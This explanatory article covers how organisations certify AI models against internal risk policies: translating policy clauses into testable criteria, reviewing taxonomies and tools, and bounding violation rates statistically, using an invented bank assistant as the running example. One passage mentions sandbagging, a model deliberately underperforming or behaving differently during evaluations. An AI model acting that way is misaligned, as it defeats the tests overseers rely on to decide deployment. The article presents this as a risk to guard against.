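# Certifying AI models before deployment: how organisations turn internal risk policies into model-specific scores

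## What it means to certify a model against an organisation's own rules

In pre-deployment certification, an organisation tests an AI model against its own written rules on risk and uses the results to decide whether to deploy it. These rules, called the organisation's *internal risk framework*, set out which AI risks it tracks, how it measures them, how much risk it accepts and who decides. The organisation can approve the model, approve it with restrictions, or reject it. A *certificate* records the decision that a named version of a model may be used for a stated purpose under stated conditions, together with the evidence for that decision.

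Two kinds of organisation issue such certificates. Banks, hospitals and government departments choose among models that other firms have built. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, approve their own models for release, often under their own published safety frameworks. The two differ mainly in the information they have. A developer knows how it trained the model and can examine its internals. A bank that buys access can only send questions and read answers, but it knows its customers and what they are likely to ask. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, assigns each risk-management task to any organisation that has enough information and capability to act on it, or substantially more than others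 in the supply chain. Under that rule, neither the developer nor the bank can leave the whole job to the other.

In an invented example, a bank wants an assistant to answer customers' questions on its website and expects 2,000,000 conversations a year. It can choose model A or model B, both from outside suppliers, or neither. The bank's policy forbids the assistant from disclosing another customer's data or giving personal investment advice. Rare failures matter at this volume, because a failure that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000 would happen 20 times a year.

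### Model, system and use

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A system is the model plus everything around it, such as standing instructions, the records it can look up, filters on its answers, and the handover to human staff. A use is that system doing a particular job for particular people.

The bank's two rules show why the distinction matters. Whether the assistant reveals a stranger's balance depends mostly on the system. If the surrounding software gives the model only the records of the customer who has logged in, the model has little to leak. Whether the assistant gives investment advice depends more on how the model replies when a customer asks whether to move her savings into shares. The use matters too, since the same reply might be acceptable in a tool for the bank's licensed advisers. "Certifying a model" is therefore shorthand for approving one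 model version, inside one system, for one use.

Other papers make similar distinctions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts reviews into model-level, system-level and governance-level work, and notes that controls on the model do not stop someone from stealing its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) focuses on use. It proposes a machine-readable score for one system in one deployment, with five dimensions (risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability). It argues that every other safety-critical technology already has a certification regime for deployment, a broad claim that fits aircraft reasonably well. The proposed score would serve regulators and insurers, so it would measure a system against law and insurance practice rather than the deploying company's own policy.

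### Neighbouring practices

A benchmark evaluation runs a model through a fixed set of tasks and reports a result. Using the same tasks for every model makes the results comparable, but nobody has to make a decision based on them. Model A could beat model B on every public test of reasoning and still be more likely to break an organisation's rule against recommending funds to customers.

Model validation in banks comes closer to this kind of certification. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) described the US practice of the time, under supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7, as internal review by an independent group within the bank, which then feeds into periodic outside examination. Validators mostly check whether a model does its job correctly, for instance whether it predicts loan defaults well. Certification against a conduct policy instead checks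 whether the model follows the bank's rules, so even sound investment advice counts as a violation if the bank has a rule against giving it.

The word "certification" also has a narrower meaning among standards bodies. The IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes the definition in the international vocabulary ISO/IEC 17000: "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". An attestation is a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry that reproduces the 2020 edition of the vocabulary, adds that attestation by the first party, the supplier, is called a declaration, while attestation by the second party, the customer, has no special name. Strictly, then, a frontier developer that approves its own model issues a declaration, and a bank that approves a supplier's model issues an attestation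 with no special name. Calling both results certificates is convenient, but it should not be taken to mean that a third party examined the model.

A supplier may well show the bank a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. This is third-party certification in the strict sense, but it certifies an organisation. ISO (2023), the international standards body, says the standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes that govern its AI work, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. ISO (2025) notes that certifiers can also build it into schemes for AI products, processes or services under a further standard, ISO/IEC 17065. In that sort of product certification, an outside body would examine the product itself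 against published requirements. The 42001 certificate is evidence that the supplier has procedures for handling AI risk, but it contains no figure for how often model A gives investment advice.

The European Union's AI Act has a procedure that looks, at first sight, much like an internal certificate. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses, credit scoring among them. The provider, roughly the firm that develops such a system or puts its name on it, must carry out a conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements. As the European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out, for points 2 to 8 of Annex III providers do this by internal control, without a notified body (an outside assessor that a national authority has designated). *Annex VI*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's edition, gives the provider three things to check:

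- its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act;
- the technical documentation shows that the system meets the Act's requirements;
- the design and development process, and the monitoring after release, are consistent with that documentation.

Biometric systems, which fall under point 1, are subject to stricter rules. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the quality management system and the documentation under the European Commission's *Annex VII*. Any high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

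The European Union's high-risk rules, which underlie this procedure, do not apply until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. They had been due on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The same regulation treats a model as one part of a system, and requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

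Internal control and an internal certificate share a weakness, because in both the party that wants approval does the checking. But internal control applies the Act's requirements, which a company cannot relax by scoring well on its own scale. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) works through the example of a financial institution with a credit-scoring system. The institution can use one set of model documentation, bias evaluations and decision logs for certification, internal governance and legal conformity. It still records the legal classification of "high-risk" beside its own assessment, and does not treat a favourable internal measurement as a substitute for its statutory duty. The invented bank's assistant only answers customers' questions and is not listed in Annex III. The bank must still follow other laws, such as those on data protection and financial advice, but the Act requires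 no conformity assessment, so the bank's own framework becomes the main check before deployment.

Where the Act applies, it sets no pass mark. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that no major regulatory framework puts "acceptable risk" into numbers, and proposes a two-stage remedy. First, an authority fixes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of disturbances to the input, ε. The developer then uses statistical tests to verify that the system meets the limit within that range. The paper works through the example of an automatic emergency brake. The tests produce a *statistical certificate*, which is a proven upper bound, at a stated confidence, on how often a model fails on a stated kind of input. An organisation can keep the certificate on file as evidence, but it still has to decide whether the bound is low enough and whether that kind of input is the one that matters.

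### The home inspection as a model

Piorkowski and two co-authors, all at IBM Research, gave an early statement of the idea. An organisation often has to judge a model that already exists, perhaps from a vendor or a company it has bought, with no record of how the model was developed and no access to the people who made it. The assessor is then in the position of a home inspector, who did not watch the house being built but can test it, write a report and recommend repairs. An AI assessor must at least be able to send the model inputs, ideally like those it will receive in use, and examine the outputs. Piorkowski and colleagues meant this testing to supplement governance of the development process.

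They named five dimensions that assessors could already measure: performance and uncertainty, fairness, privacy, robustness against attack, and explainability. They also said that a good metric measures the thing of interest and gives the same value for an unchanged model, whoever does the measuring. It works across different types of model, improves when the model improves, and differs between two models only when their risk really differs. A summary of several metrics must also be understandable to its reader, show how each metric contributed, and reliably reflect the context of use.

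Much of the paper is about what could go wrong. It counts more than 70 metrics for fairness alone. A summary score can hide critical information, and people often drop its caveats when they repeat it, as when newspapers report a candidate's lead and omit the margin of error. A regulator and a business owner also want different things from the same summary. Organisations have to weigh standard metrics, which allow comparison, against metrics fitted to a use, which may not. The bank mostly avoids this last problem because A and B are competing for the same job, but a firm that wants to rank a chatbot against a fraud detector would still face it.

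The paper sets out an agenda and contains no worked assessment of a model. Most of its examples are predictive models with a definite output, such as a price or a credit decision. Its dimensions were chosen partly because metrics for them already existed, whereas a company with a written policy has to start from a rule, such as "No personal investment advice", that has no off-the-shelf metric.

### The inference behind a certificate

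Every certificate of this kind rests on an argument, whether or not anyone writes it out:

1. The criteria capture what the policy forbids.
2. The tests correctly estimate how often the model breaks the criteria.
3. The organisation has rightly converted those rates into risk for the intended use.
4. The combined score hides no unacceptable failure.
5. The threshold expresses a justified tolerance.
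6. The deployed model behaves, and people use it, as in the tests.

Therefore the model may be deployed for that use.

A *criterion* is one testable statement derived from a policy, which a model's answer either meets or breaks. Suppose the bank writes, "The assistant does not recommend a named investment product to a customer." This is easy to test, but an assistant that told a retired customer to sell all their shares would pass, although it had plainly given personal advice. Premise 1 would be false, and testing against that criterion would not reveal it.

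The *violation rate* is the share of relevant inputs on which the model breaks a criterion. The bank estimates this rate from a sample of test conversations, in which a *judge*, either a person or another language model, decides whether each answer breaks the criterion. The estimate in premise 2 can be wrong if the sample is small or unlike real conversations, or if the judge makes mistakes.

To assess risk, the bank needs exposure and severity as well as the violation rate. *Exposure* is how often, in a year of the intended use, a situation arises in which the model could break the criterion. A *severity weight* is a number for how bad one violation of a criterion is compared with one violation of another. If few customers ask about investments, a model that often breaks the criterion on that subject may do less harm in a year than one that very occasionally discloses a stranger's account.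 The bank combines violation rates, exposure and severity weights into a *risk score*, one number for one model in one use, where higher means worse. Premise 3 covers this conversion, and the severity weights are partly a value judgement that no test can settle.

Adding up a model's scores creates the danger in premise 4. Model A might occasionally disclose customers' data, yet be so careful about investments that its total risk score is lower than Model B's. One remedy is a *knock-out criterion*, which rejects any model that fails it, whatever the model's other results.

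The bank then sets its *risk tolerance*, the amount of harm, or chance of harm, that it will accept. From this it derives a *threshold*, the value of a score or rate beyond which it does not approve a model. Both apply to the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after filters and other safeguards are in place. If the bank picks its threshold after seeing the scores, so that its favourite model passes, the threshold is not based on a justified tolerance.

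The comparison with a house is weakest for premise 6, because a house does not change when the inspector leaves. A supplier can update a model after certification, and customers can find uses for an assistant that nobody tested. A model may also behave differently under test. Barrett and colleagues include "sandbagging", deliberate underperformance during evaluations of hazardous capabilities, among the risks that developers should consider.

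All six premises could be true of a certificate that nobody outside the bank's risk department can check. Checking it requires an *audit trail*, a versioned record that lets someone else reconstruct how a score and a decision came about.

The argument holds only if all six premises are true, so it is weaker than any one of them. Suppose the bank is 95% sure of each. If the premises are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If they are not independent, the chance is between 70% and 95%. If a premise is false, the bank lacks the reason it thought it had for calling the model safe, though the model may not be dangerous. Effort on one premise cannot make up for neglect of the others. If the bank ran enough well-judged test conversations to make premise 2 certain, the figure for independent premises would rise only from 74% to 77%.

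## Turning a written policy into criteria and tests

A certificate first assumes that the criteria capture what the policy forbids. The bank starts with a sentence in its policy, "The assistant must not give personal investment advice", and files it under a risk category, such as advice in a regulated profession, to find out which published tests might apply. Compliance staff then write one or more criteria for it. Testers write prompts that give the model a chance to break a criterion, such as a message from a customer who has inherited £40,000 and wants to know where to put it. Finally, a judge marks the model's answer.

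Any of these steps can lose part of the rule, and no later step will put it back or show that it is missing.

### Risk categories and the mappings between them

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy, or organised list, of AI risks. The taxonomy is unusually close to policy language because it is based on eight government policies (from the EU, the US and China) and 16 policies from nine companies that develop models. The researchers read every document line by line and grouped clauses on the same subject by hand. They did not use language models for this work because they feared the models would invent entries. The taxonomy contains 314 specific risks, arranged under three levels of increasingly broad headings, with 45 headings at the first level, 16 at the second and four at the third.

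AIR 2024 records OpenAI's and Google's rules on professional advice under shared categories for advice in regulated fields. This is sensible for comparing companies, but it omits the rules' conditions. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession, along with misleading claims of expertise, so a licence may make the advice acceptable. The bank's rule has no such exception.

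Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, describe IBM's taxonomy, which sorts risks by where they arise: in the input (largely training data), during inference (attacks on a running model), in the output, or outside the technology altogether. IBM also publishes tools that link the atlas's entries to those in other taxonomies. It keeps the links in SSSOM, a standard file format for mappings between vocabularies, in which a link normally carries a label for how well the two terms fit:

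- *Exact match*: either term can replace the other almost anywhere.
- *Close match*: the terms are interchangeable for some purposes only.
- *Broad match*: the other taxonomy's term covers more ground. A narrow match is the reverse.
- *Related match*: the terms are connected, but neither is a version of the other.

The atlas's entry for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported output, lists two related risks. "Confabulation", from the US standards agency NIST, is nearly a synonym, while "overreliance", from the security group OWASP, concerns how far people trust a model. A firm that treated both as exact matches could measure how often a model invents facts and then mark overreliance as tested without observing any users.

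The bank has the same problem with the atlas's "incomplete advice", which means advice that a model gives without enough information. Sound, fully informed investment advice breaks the bank's rule but is not incomplete, so tests for the atlas's risk would miss much of what the bank wants to stop. The bank should record the label with each link and write its own test wherever the match is not exact.

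An organisation must also decide which risks apply to a customer-service assistant. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) automates a first pass at this decision. Its program takes a description of a use and one risk from a taxonomy, forms the claim that the risk applies, breaks it into smaller claims and searches the web for evidence on each. If the evidence supports more than half of the smaller claims, the program adds the risk and the sources to a "risk card". The program reached an F1 score (which balances missed risks against false alarms, 1 being perfect) of 0.91 on 320 pairs of use and risk. Recorded AI incidents supplied 200 of the pairs, and ChatGPT generated the other 120 as cases where the risk does not apply.

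The program's main advantage over an ordinary language model is in the evidence it provides, since the two did about equally well when asked whether a risk applied. When the team checked 75 of the ordinary model's citations, only 14 were correct in every detail. Three experts who reviewed 50 of the program's records agreed with one another 72% of the time on average. A card doesn't give the likelihood or impact of a risk, and it will probably omit hazards that nobody has written about, as Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge.

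### One risk, two rules

IBM's policy format, which Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) present in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, is meant to specify what an answer may contain, which a risk category alone does not do. For each risk, the policy's writers describe the requests it covers and choose a type of reply, such as a refusal, a redirection, a partial answer or a transfer to a human. They also name an "exception", a code that the software raises when an answer breaks the policy. Then they list, in plain sentences, what the reply cannot contain and what it may contain. The entries in the first list can serve as criteria with little change.

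The worked example is a tourism assistant that receives questions about alcohol. Where adults may legally drink, a rule covers requests from or about minors. The assistant must refuse these and must not explain how minors get alcohol or avoid age checks, but it may state the legal drinking age and describe what alcohol does to a developing body. Where alcohol is illegal, the rule covers every request about alcohol. The assistant redirects politely and must not give any information about alcoholic drinks, though it may suggest non-alcoholic ones.

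Suppose a 17-year-old asks why she cannot order a beer. The permissive country's policy calls for a reply about the drinking age and the developing brain, but on a plain reading that reply breaks the other country's policy. A single "alcohol" test set could not serve both countries, and a model's published score on alcohol safety would mean little until the reader knew which policy it was measured against.

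The same file can drive the production of test data, in five stages:

1. A language model receives the policy's fields and some example questions, and writes new questions meant to provoke a violation.
2. A measure of text overlap removes near-duplicates.
3. Granite Guardian, an IBM model that classifies text, keeps only the questions that are unsafe under this policy.
4. A language model writes a compliant answer to each question, guided by the "may contain" list.
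5. Granite Guardian discards any answer that it classifies as unsafe.

The pairs can train a model, and the questions alone can test one. However, the third stage removes harmless questions, so the remaining set cannot show whether an assistant refuses a customer who only wants to know what a fund is. IBM also offers a later version of Granite Guardian to check answers against a policy. A bank that used one version to filter the questions and the other to judge the answers might miss the same problems at both steps.

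Baracaldo and colleagues tried the format on two small groups. The first, which included legal experts, cybersecurity specialists and AI scientists, received 102 rough draft policies compiled from existing benchmarks and risk frameworks. Five participants debated and edited the drafts, and a sixth, with real authority in the organisation, approved or rejected each as if it were about to go live. They cut the pool to 80 by merging duplicates and regrouping risks. The approver rejected some policies because the risk did not need mitigating in that setting. In the second group, three lawyers wrote a new policy from scratch, copying the file into Word to edit it. Both groups largely ignored the administrative fields, including the version number that an auditor would later need.

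The studies are good evidence that lawyers can read and write the format, but weak evidence that it produces better criteria, because IBM tested its own product on nine people and reports no comparison with policies in ordinary prose.

### Can a language model find the rules?

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns policy documents into rules. It finds passages that impose a duty and rewrites each as a rule with fields for who must comply, the hazard, the conditions, the exceptions and the evidence required. It then merges duplicates and labels each rule as testable or not. The program processed four long documents for about $20 in total. Datla, Vurity and colleagues estimate that experienced annotators need five to eight minutes to write out one rule.

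The team compared the program's output with rules that two annotators had extracted by hand and a senior reviewer had reconciled. For Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, the program produced a rule for 55% of the passages where the humans had found one. For NIST's risk framework, the US health-privacy rule HIPAA and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the figure was 71% to 76%. The content of the rules matched much less well, with the similarity of their fields averaging between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

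Datla and colleagues describe the rules as closely matching human baselines. That claim is defensible for locating passages but hard to reconcile with the figures on content. Some of the gap between the two is ordinary disagreement, because the annotators also agreed less about a rule's hazard than about whether a passage contained a rule. A better model closes only part of the gap. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini with added checks and repairs covered 94% of passages, but its field similarity was still only 0.39. The program is known to drop qualifiers, miss exceptions, and confuse "may", "should" and "shall". If it dropped the word "personal" from the bank's rule, an assistant could fail for making a general remark about spreading risk.

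*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) extracted rules from a harder source, the design documents of two internal business applications. The best of the four models tested, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules that security engineers had identified for a human-resources application and 19.4% of those for a security application. The other three found between 2.8% and 17.8%. All four models are now old, and a compliance policy states its rules more explicitly than a design document does, so a current model should do better on the bank's text. But if the model misses a rule, that rule gets no criterion or test, and no test failure will reveal the omission, so somebody still has to check the extracted list against the whole policy.

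### Two systems that go from policy text to a score

For *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) wrote ten short policies, one for each safety domain, and used a platform called Aymara to generate 25 adversarial prompts per policy. All 250 prompts were put to 20 commercial models in May and June 2025, and the platform marked each answer safe or unsafe. Scores are the percentage of answers marked safe, so higher is better. The models' average scores across the ten domains ranged from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. Scores varied more by domain, from an average of 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation.

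The same proprietary model wrote the prompts and scored the answers. A second AI system then checked for inconsistent scoring and flagged 24 prompts, which Contreras removed. One person marked 226 of the remaining 4,520 answers without seeing the scores, and agreed with the platform on 93% of them. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.85. This agreement is respectable, but it comes from a single rater who marked only answers to the prompts that were kept. The bank would also need to correct statistically for the remaining scoring error before trusting a violation rate.

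After correction for multiple comparisons, no two models differed significantly, so the ranking of models is uncertain. Contreras works for Aymara, which sells the platform. Contreras has withheld the full set of prompts to prevent developers from training on it, which means outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly.

The bank could easily misread the scores in the two domains closest to its own rules. The privacy policy also prohibits impersonating real people, so a model can fail by inventing a celebrity's confession, which has little to do with disclosing a stranger's bank balance. The low scores largely reflect requests about public figures. The three privacy prompts that Contreras discarded, and therefore published, concern Joe Biden, Taylor Swift and Sheryl Sandberg.

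The policy on professional advice prohibits financial advice "without including a clear disclaimer". A model that suggested an investment and added a disclaimer might pass despite breaking the bank's rule. Inconsistent scoring also eliminated five prompts from this domain, more than from any other, including one that asked for the best stock for a first-time buyer. Dropping that prompt is reasonable in a general comparison of models, but it is a central case for the bank, so the criterion needs rewriting if a judge cannot score it consistently.

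Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenticEval*, start from regulations. They divide the work among four agents, each of them a language model with its own instructions:

- The first agent breaks the text into single rules and searches the web for examples of compliance and violation.
- The second writes a group of questions for each rule (a plain one, a disguised one, multiple-choice and true-or-false versions, and one with an image) and attaches a judging criterion to each.
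- The third judges the answers.
- The fourth studies the failures and directs a harder round of questions.

Over successive rounds on the EU AI Act, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 72.50% to 36.36%. This shows that the method is good at finding weaknesses, but the lower rate doesn't measure how often GPT-5 would break a rule in ordinary use, because the later questions target failures the system has already found.

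Wang and colleagues checked 100 judged cases by hand for each of three frameworks, and kappa was between 0.77 and 0.81. Their check on the extraction of rules, which premise 1 depends on, was much weaker. It measured whether rules from the same part of a regulation resembled one another, so a set of rules could pass even if it left out half the regulation. They call the extraction a technical interpretation, not a binding legal judgment.

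A score named after a regulation can also mislead, because it may cover only part of that regulation. The EU AI Act scores in *AgenticEval* concern practices that the Act restricts or bans, such as social scoring and real-time biometric identification. Datla and colleagues drew 51 rules from the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and could not check any of them by looking at a model's inputs and outputs. A supplier could truthfully advertise a high "EU AI Act score" that had no bearing on any of those rules.

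### Rules that resist testing

Datla and colleagues extracted 427 rules from five documents and labelled 58.8% of them testable by some means. Only 50, or about 12%, were testable by checking a system's inputs and outputs. The share was higher for the health-privacy rule (31 of 77) and lower for Microsoft's standard (7 of 140). It should be higher still for a chatbot conduct policy, since most of such a policy concerns the chatbot's answers. For rules that can't be tested this way, the team lists evidence such as logs, configuration settings, data, code repositories, access controls and signed statements.

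Suppose the bank's policy requires that the supplier trained the model only on data it had the right to use. The bank would need the supplier's records, a warranty in the contract or a right to audit. Asking the model would be pointless, because a model has no dependable record of its own training. The *AI Risk Atlas* contains many risks of this type, such as uncertain data provenance and undocumented training data.

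Documents can also be checked systematically. *PASTA* (2026) scores a written description of a system from 0 to 5 against each clause of a policy. In a sample result, the description scored 3 on one clause because the name "Crop Health Monitor" might suggest real-time monitoring, which the system did not support. Such a check can find contradictions and omissions in a description, but it cannot show that the description is true.

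A vague rule causes a different problem, because it is easy to score models against it. One of the frameworks in *AgenticEval* is a set of principles for finance from Singapore's monetary authority, which includes fairness. The 11 models scored between 31.25% and 75% on fairness, but the program had derived its definition of fairness from the document and the web, and no bank had agreed to that definition.

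If the bank's policy says "treat customers fairly", the bank has to decide what "fairly" means. It might decide that customers with different names should get equally helpful answers to the same question. Testers can check this by sending a message twice with only the name changed, and the criterion is that both answers offer the same options. The bank might also decide that the assistant must mention a cheaper account when one would meet the customer's stated need. It should record any part of "fairly" that its criteria don't cover as untested, and name a person responsible for that part.

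Rules can also be in tension with each other. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 human-labelled cases from working chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one policy. In its main example, a customer with diabetes asks about a lunch option. One rule permits product descriptions and another prohibits personal medical advice. The rules cover different parts of the answer, so the assistant can describe the product and leave out the health advice.

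To make such cases testable, the researchers break each rule into a trigger (when it applies), a scope (which part of the answer it governs) and an effect (what it requires or forbids). For each question, they then list what the answer must do and what it must not do. An answer is wrong if it fails to do anything required or does anything forbidden.

Five models broke between 2.4% and 4.2% of the rules when tested on one rule at a time, but mishandled between 15.9% and 49.3% of questions that combined the same rules. The researchers designed the questions to be difficult, so these rates don't represent ordinary use, but the comparison suggests that testing a policy only clause by clause can miss failures. The judge's verdicts agreed with human labels 80.5% of the time when R and F were written out, compared with 56.5% when it had the whole policy and had to work out what applied.

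Sometimes two rules really do conflict. Suppose the bank also tells its assistant to warn customers who are about to make a serious financial mistake, and a customer writes that tomorrow she will put her whole pension into one company's shares. Replying "Don't do it" would warn her, but it would also be personal investment advice. Baracaldo and colleagues provide a tool that compares policies on similar topics and flags content that one allows and the other forbids, for experts to review. It might find this pair, but only the policy's owner can decide which rule takes priority, because a tester who quietly picked one would be changing the bank's policy without authority.

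### The bank's two rules as criteria

| Step | Customer data | Investment advice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sentence | The assistant must not disclose another customer's data. | The assistant must not give personal investment advice. |
| Risk category | Disclosure of personal information | Advice in a regulated profession |
| Criterion | The answer reveals nothing about any identifiable customer except the one logged in, including whether that person is a customer. | The answer does not recommend, openly or by implication, that the customer buy, sell, hold or switch any investment, named or unnamed. A disclaimer makes no difference. |
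| Still allowed | The customer's own data, including joint accounts and the names of people she has paid | Explaining what a product is, what it costs and its general risks; offering a licensed adviser |
| Test prompt | "My brother banks with you. Has his salary arrived?" | "I'm 67 and the market scares me. Should I get out of shares?" |
| Answer that breaks the criterion | "I can't give details, but his account was credited today." | "This isn't advice, but at your age most people would choose bonds." |

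The exceptions for joint accounts and payees were not in the policy. Somebody had to notice that without them, an assistant would fail the criterion by reading customers their own statements, and the policy's owner had to approve the change.

The data test also needs a record that the model could leak, so testers can plant an invented one for the brother in the material the model receives. They can give it an unusual salary figure that a program can search for in the answers. A judge must still read the answers for partial disclosures like the one in the table. If the real system never gives the model other customers' records, the test shows what the model would do if that safeguard failed, and testers need to check the safeguard separately.

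Implied advice is harder to judge than a leaked number, but the task can be split. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) checks contracts against company policy by having a language model answer small questions about the text, while a separate program applies explicit logical rules to the answers. The bank's judge could likewise answer whether the reply concerns an investment and whether it suggests what this customer should do about it. A program would then record a violation if both answers were yes. Compliance staff who disputed a verdict could see which answer was wrong.

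The "still allowed" row needs its own prompts. Contreras counted refusals as safe, which suits a study of unsafe content, but an assistant that refused every question would then score 100%. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses lists of what an organisation allows and denies. Its 5,920 queries, some routine and some adversarial, cover eight industry scenarios.

### Measuring how much of the policy the tests cover

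AIR 2024 uses a simple coverage score, the share of its 45 third-level categories that a company's policy covers, with half credit for a mention without detail. Four companies scored above 70%. The paper cautions that wide coverage does not prove effort, and that more coverage is not always better, since some of the categories that Chinese rules require amount to censorship.

The bank can use the same arithmetic with its own policy as the list. If the policy has N clauses, of which the tests cover F fully and P partly, then

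coverage = (F + ½P) / N.

If 22 of 40 clauses are fully covered and 8 are partly covered, counting partial coverage as half gives (22 + 4) / 40, or 65%. The bank should list the ten uncovered clauses and mark those that need documents instead of prompts. A person has to draw up the list of 40 clauses, because a program that found only half of them could report 100% coverage if it supplied both the list and the tests.

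Tests also need to cover combinations of clauses. A policy with 40 clauses has 780 possible pairs, but most will never apply in the same conversation. Liu and colleagues generated policies for 30 fictional companies, with about 29 rules each, and kept only the combinations that could plausibly arise in a single request. This left an average of about eight per company, which a bank could test by hand.

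All these figures count a clause as covered once it has a criterion, however poor. The version of the advice rule that mentioned only named products would earn full credit. To test premise 1 more directly, the bank could ask compliance staff who have not seen the criteria to write some answers they consider violations and some they consider acceptable. If the criteria catch 51 of 60 violations, they capture 85% of what the staff had in mind, and the nine misses show what to rewrite. Any acceptable answers that the criteria flag show where they are too strict. No model takes part, so a failure cannot be caused by the model. The test covers only the violations that the staff think of, and they need to write new examples after each rewrite, because criteria adjusted to fit the old 60 will catch them all.

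## How much a test result proves

A certificate also depends on the tests correctly estimating how often the model breaks the criteria. Random error in a small sample, a mistaken judge or unrealistic prompts can each make that estimate wrong, and running more tests reduces only the random error. If a judge wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 50, it will keep doing so over a million answers, and the bank will get a precise but inaccurate estimate.

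Suppose the bank gives each model 1,000 privacy prompts and 1,000 investment prompts. People read every privacy answer and find that model A never breaks the privacy criterion, while model B breaks it eight times. A language model judges the investment answers and flags 5% of A's and 3% of B's.

### No failures in 1,000 tests

A's clean record does not mean that its violation rate is zero. If the true rate is p, A passes one test with probability 1 − p and passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a rate of 0.1% would get through 1,000 tests without a failure 37% of the time, so the bank cannot rule that rate out. A model with a rate of 0.5% would manage it less than 1% of the time. By convention, statisticians draw the line at 5%:

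(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 1,000 tests, p is 0.299%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. The bank can say with 95% confidence that A breaks the privacy criterion on less than 0.3% of prompts like these.

B's observed rate is 0.8%, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.35% to 1.6%. If the two models had the same true rate, the chance that all eight failures would come from B is about 1 in 260. The bank can be fairly sure that A is better at privacy, but not by how much.

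The textbook error bar would mislead here. It is calculated from the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when the observed failure rate p is zero, so it would make A look certain never to fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Even 1,000 data points are too few when failures are this rare.

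Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result, meaning a test with no failures, favours one possible failure rate over another twice as high. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public set of harmful requests, a clean result favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. A clean result on this many prompts is therefore strong evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones.

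Testers can show that a model is capable of leaking by reproducing a single leak, but they can't show that it is incapable of leaking, however many clean tests they run.

### Near-duplicate prompts

The bound of 0.3% assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose instead that the testers wrote 100 templates and a program turned each into 10 variants by changing names and phrasing. A model that handles one variant well will probably handle the other nine well too. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one variant's result gives no clue to the others and 1 if all ten always pass or fail together. With n prompts in groups of m, the effective sample size is

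n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182, independent prompts. By the rule of three, A's bound is then 1.6%.

Kaur warns that this substitution is only a first approximation, because 182 is not a real count of tests. The formula describes the spread of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. For a run with no failures and these numbers, that model gives a bound of about 1.0%, still more than three times the original figure.

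The bank cannot estimate the correlation from A's results, because A had no failures. It could use B's results instead. Eight failures spread over eight templates would suggest a low correlation, while eight in one template would suggest a high one. If B's results are too few to tell, the bank should assume a high correlation.

According to *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017), adjusting for clustering assumes that the population contains clusters missing from the sample, which can't be determined from the sample alone. The bank knows that customers will ask for other people's data in ways its 100 templates don't cover, so it should adjust.

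Repeated answers to one prompt are also near-duplicates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as one cluster. In one of its measurements, counting each answer as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that accounts for such clusters. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that, with small samples, only a Bayesian method that models the clusters gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

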